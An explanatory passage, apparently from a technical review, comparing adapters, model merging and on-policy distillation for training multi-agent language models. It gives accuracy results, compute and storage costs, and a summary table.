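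Bian and colleagues also compared distillation with merging, using the same checkpoints. On Natural Questions, a search test, the best merging method without further training raised accuracy from 42.1% to 43.7%. Distillation reached 45.4%, and a method that alternated merging with more RL reached 45.0%. Distillation took far more computation than plain merging. If 10% of the student's attempts pass the filters, distillation generates about 20 attempts for each one it trains on, half of them from the teacher. The paper doesn't report what the same amount of extra GRPO would have achieved, and the comparison did not include RAM.

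A weak teacher can also make distillation nearly useless. Bian and colleagues tried using the same model, given extra information, as the teacher. The students scored within about a point of the untrained models, while GRPO improved on those models by 9 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure on retail tasks when a model that had been given the solution graded a copy of itself.

### Costs and evidence compared

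| | Adapters | Merging | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage after training | one model plus a small adapter per skill or agent | one model | one model |
| Serving | must choose an adapter for each request | like any single model | like any single model |
| Teachers | none | none, but needs finished specialists | one or more, running during training |
| General abilities | exact recovery with adapter off, possible losses with it on | IFEval roughly stable for Qwen, lower for Llama | earlier losses repaired where a teacher covered the ability |
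| Evidence from several agents | *SOTOPIA-π* and the three games | none | none |

Adapters save the most space when a team of agents would otherwise need separate models. Seven full copies of a 4-billion-parameter model take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. One copy with seven adapters, each 1.6% of its size, takes up about 9 gigabytes. But a server normally can't reuse one agent's processing of a long shared document for another agent, because their adapters produce different internal results from the same text.

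Merging uses the least compute of any way to get a single model from existing specialists. RAM took about 75 seconds to combine three 7-billion-parameter agents. However, the specialists must share the same starting model, and the only ways to correct a bad result are to change the merge settings or train further.

Distillation needs a lot of memory during training, but the finished model runs without the teachers. Twelve teachers the size of Solar Open 2 would fill about six terabytes at two bytes per weight. Upstage kept one teacher at a time on the graphics processors and the rest in ordinary memory, and grouped prompts by teacher to avoid constant swapping.

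Merging and distillation have been tested only on agents that work alone. Among the tests of adapters with several agents, only *SOTOPIA-π* included general knowledge. An adapter would also suit a model like Kimi K2.5, since ordinary chat could run on weights that swarm training never changed. It wouldn't protect people who use the swarm from a loss of general abilities, because the orchestrator needs its knowledge, instruction following and refusals while the adapter is on.
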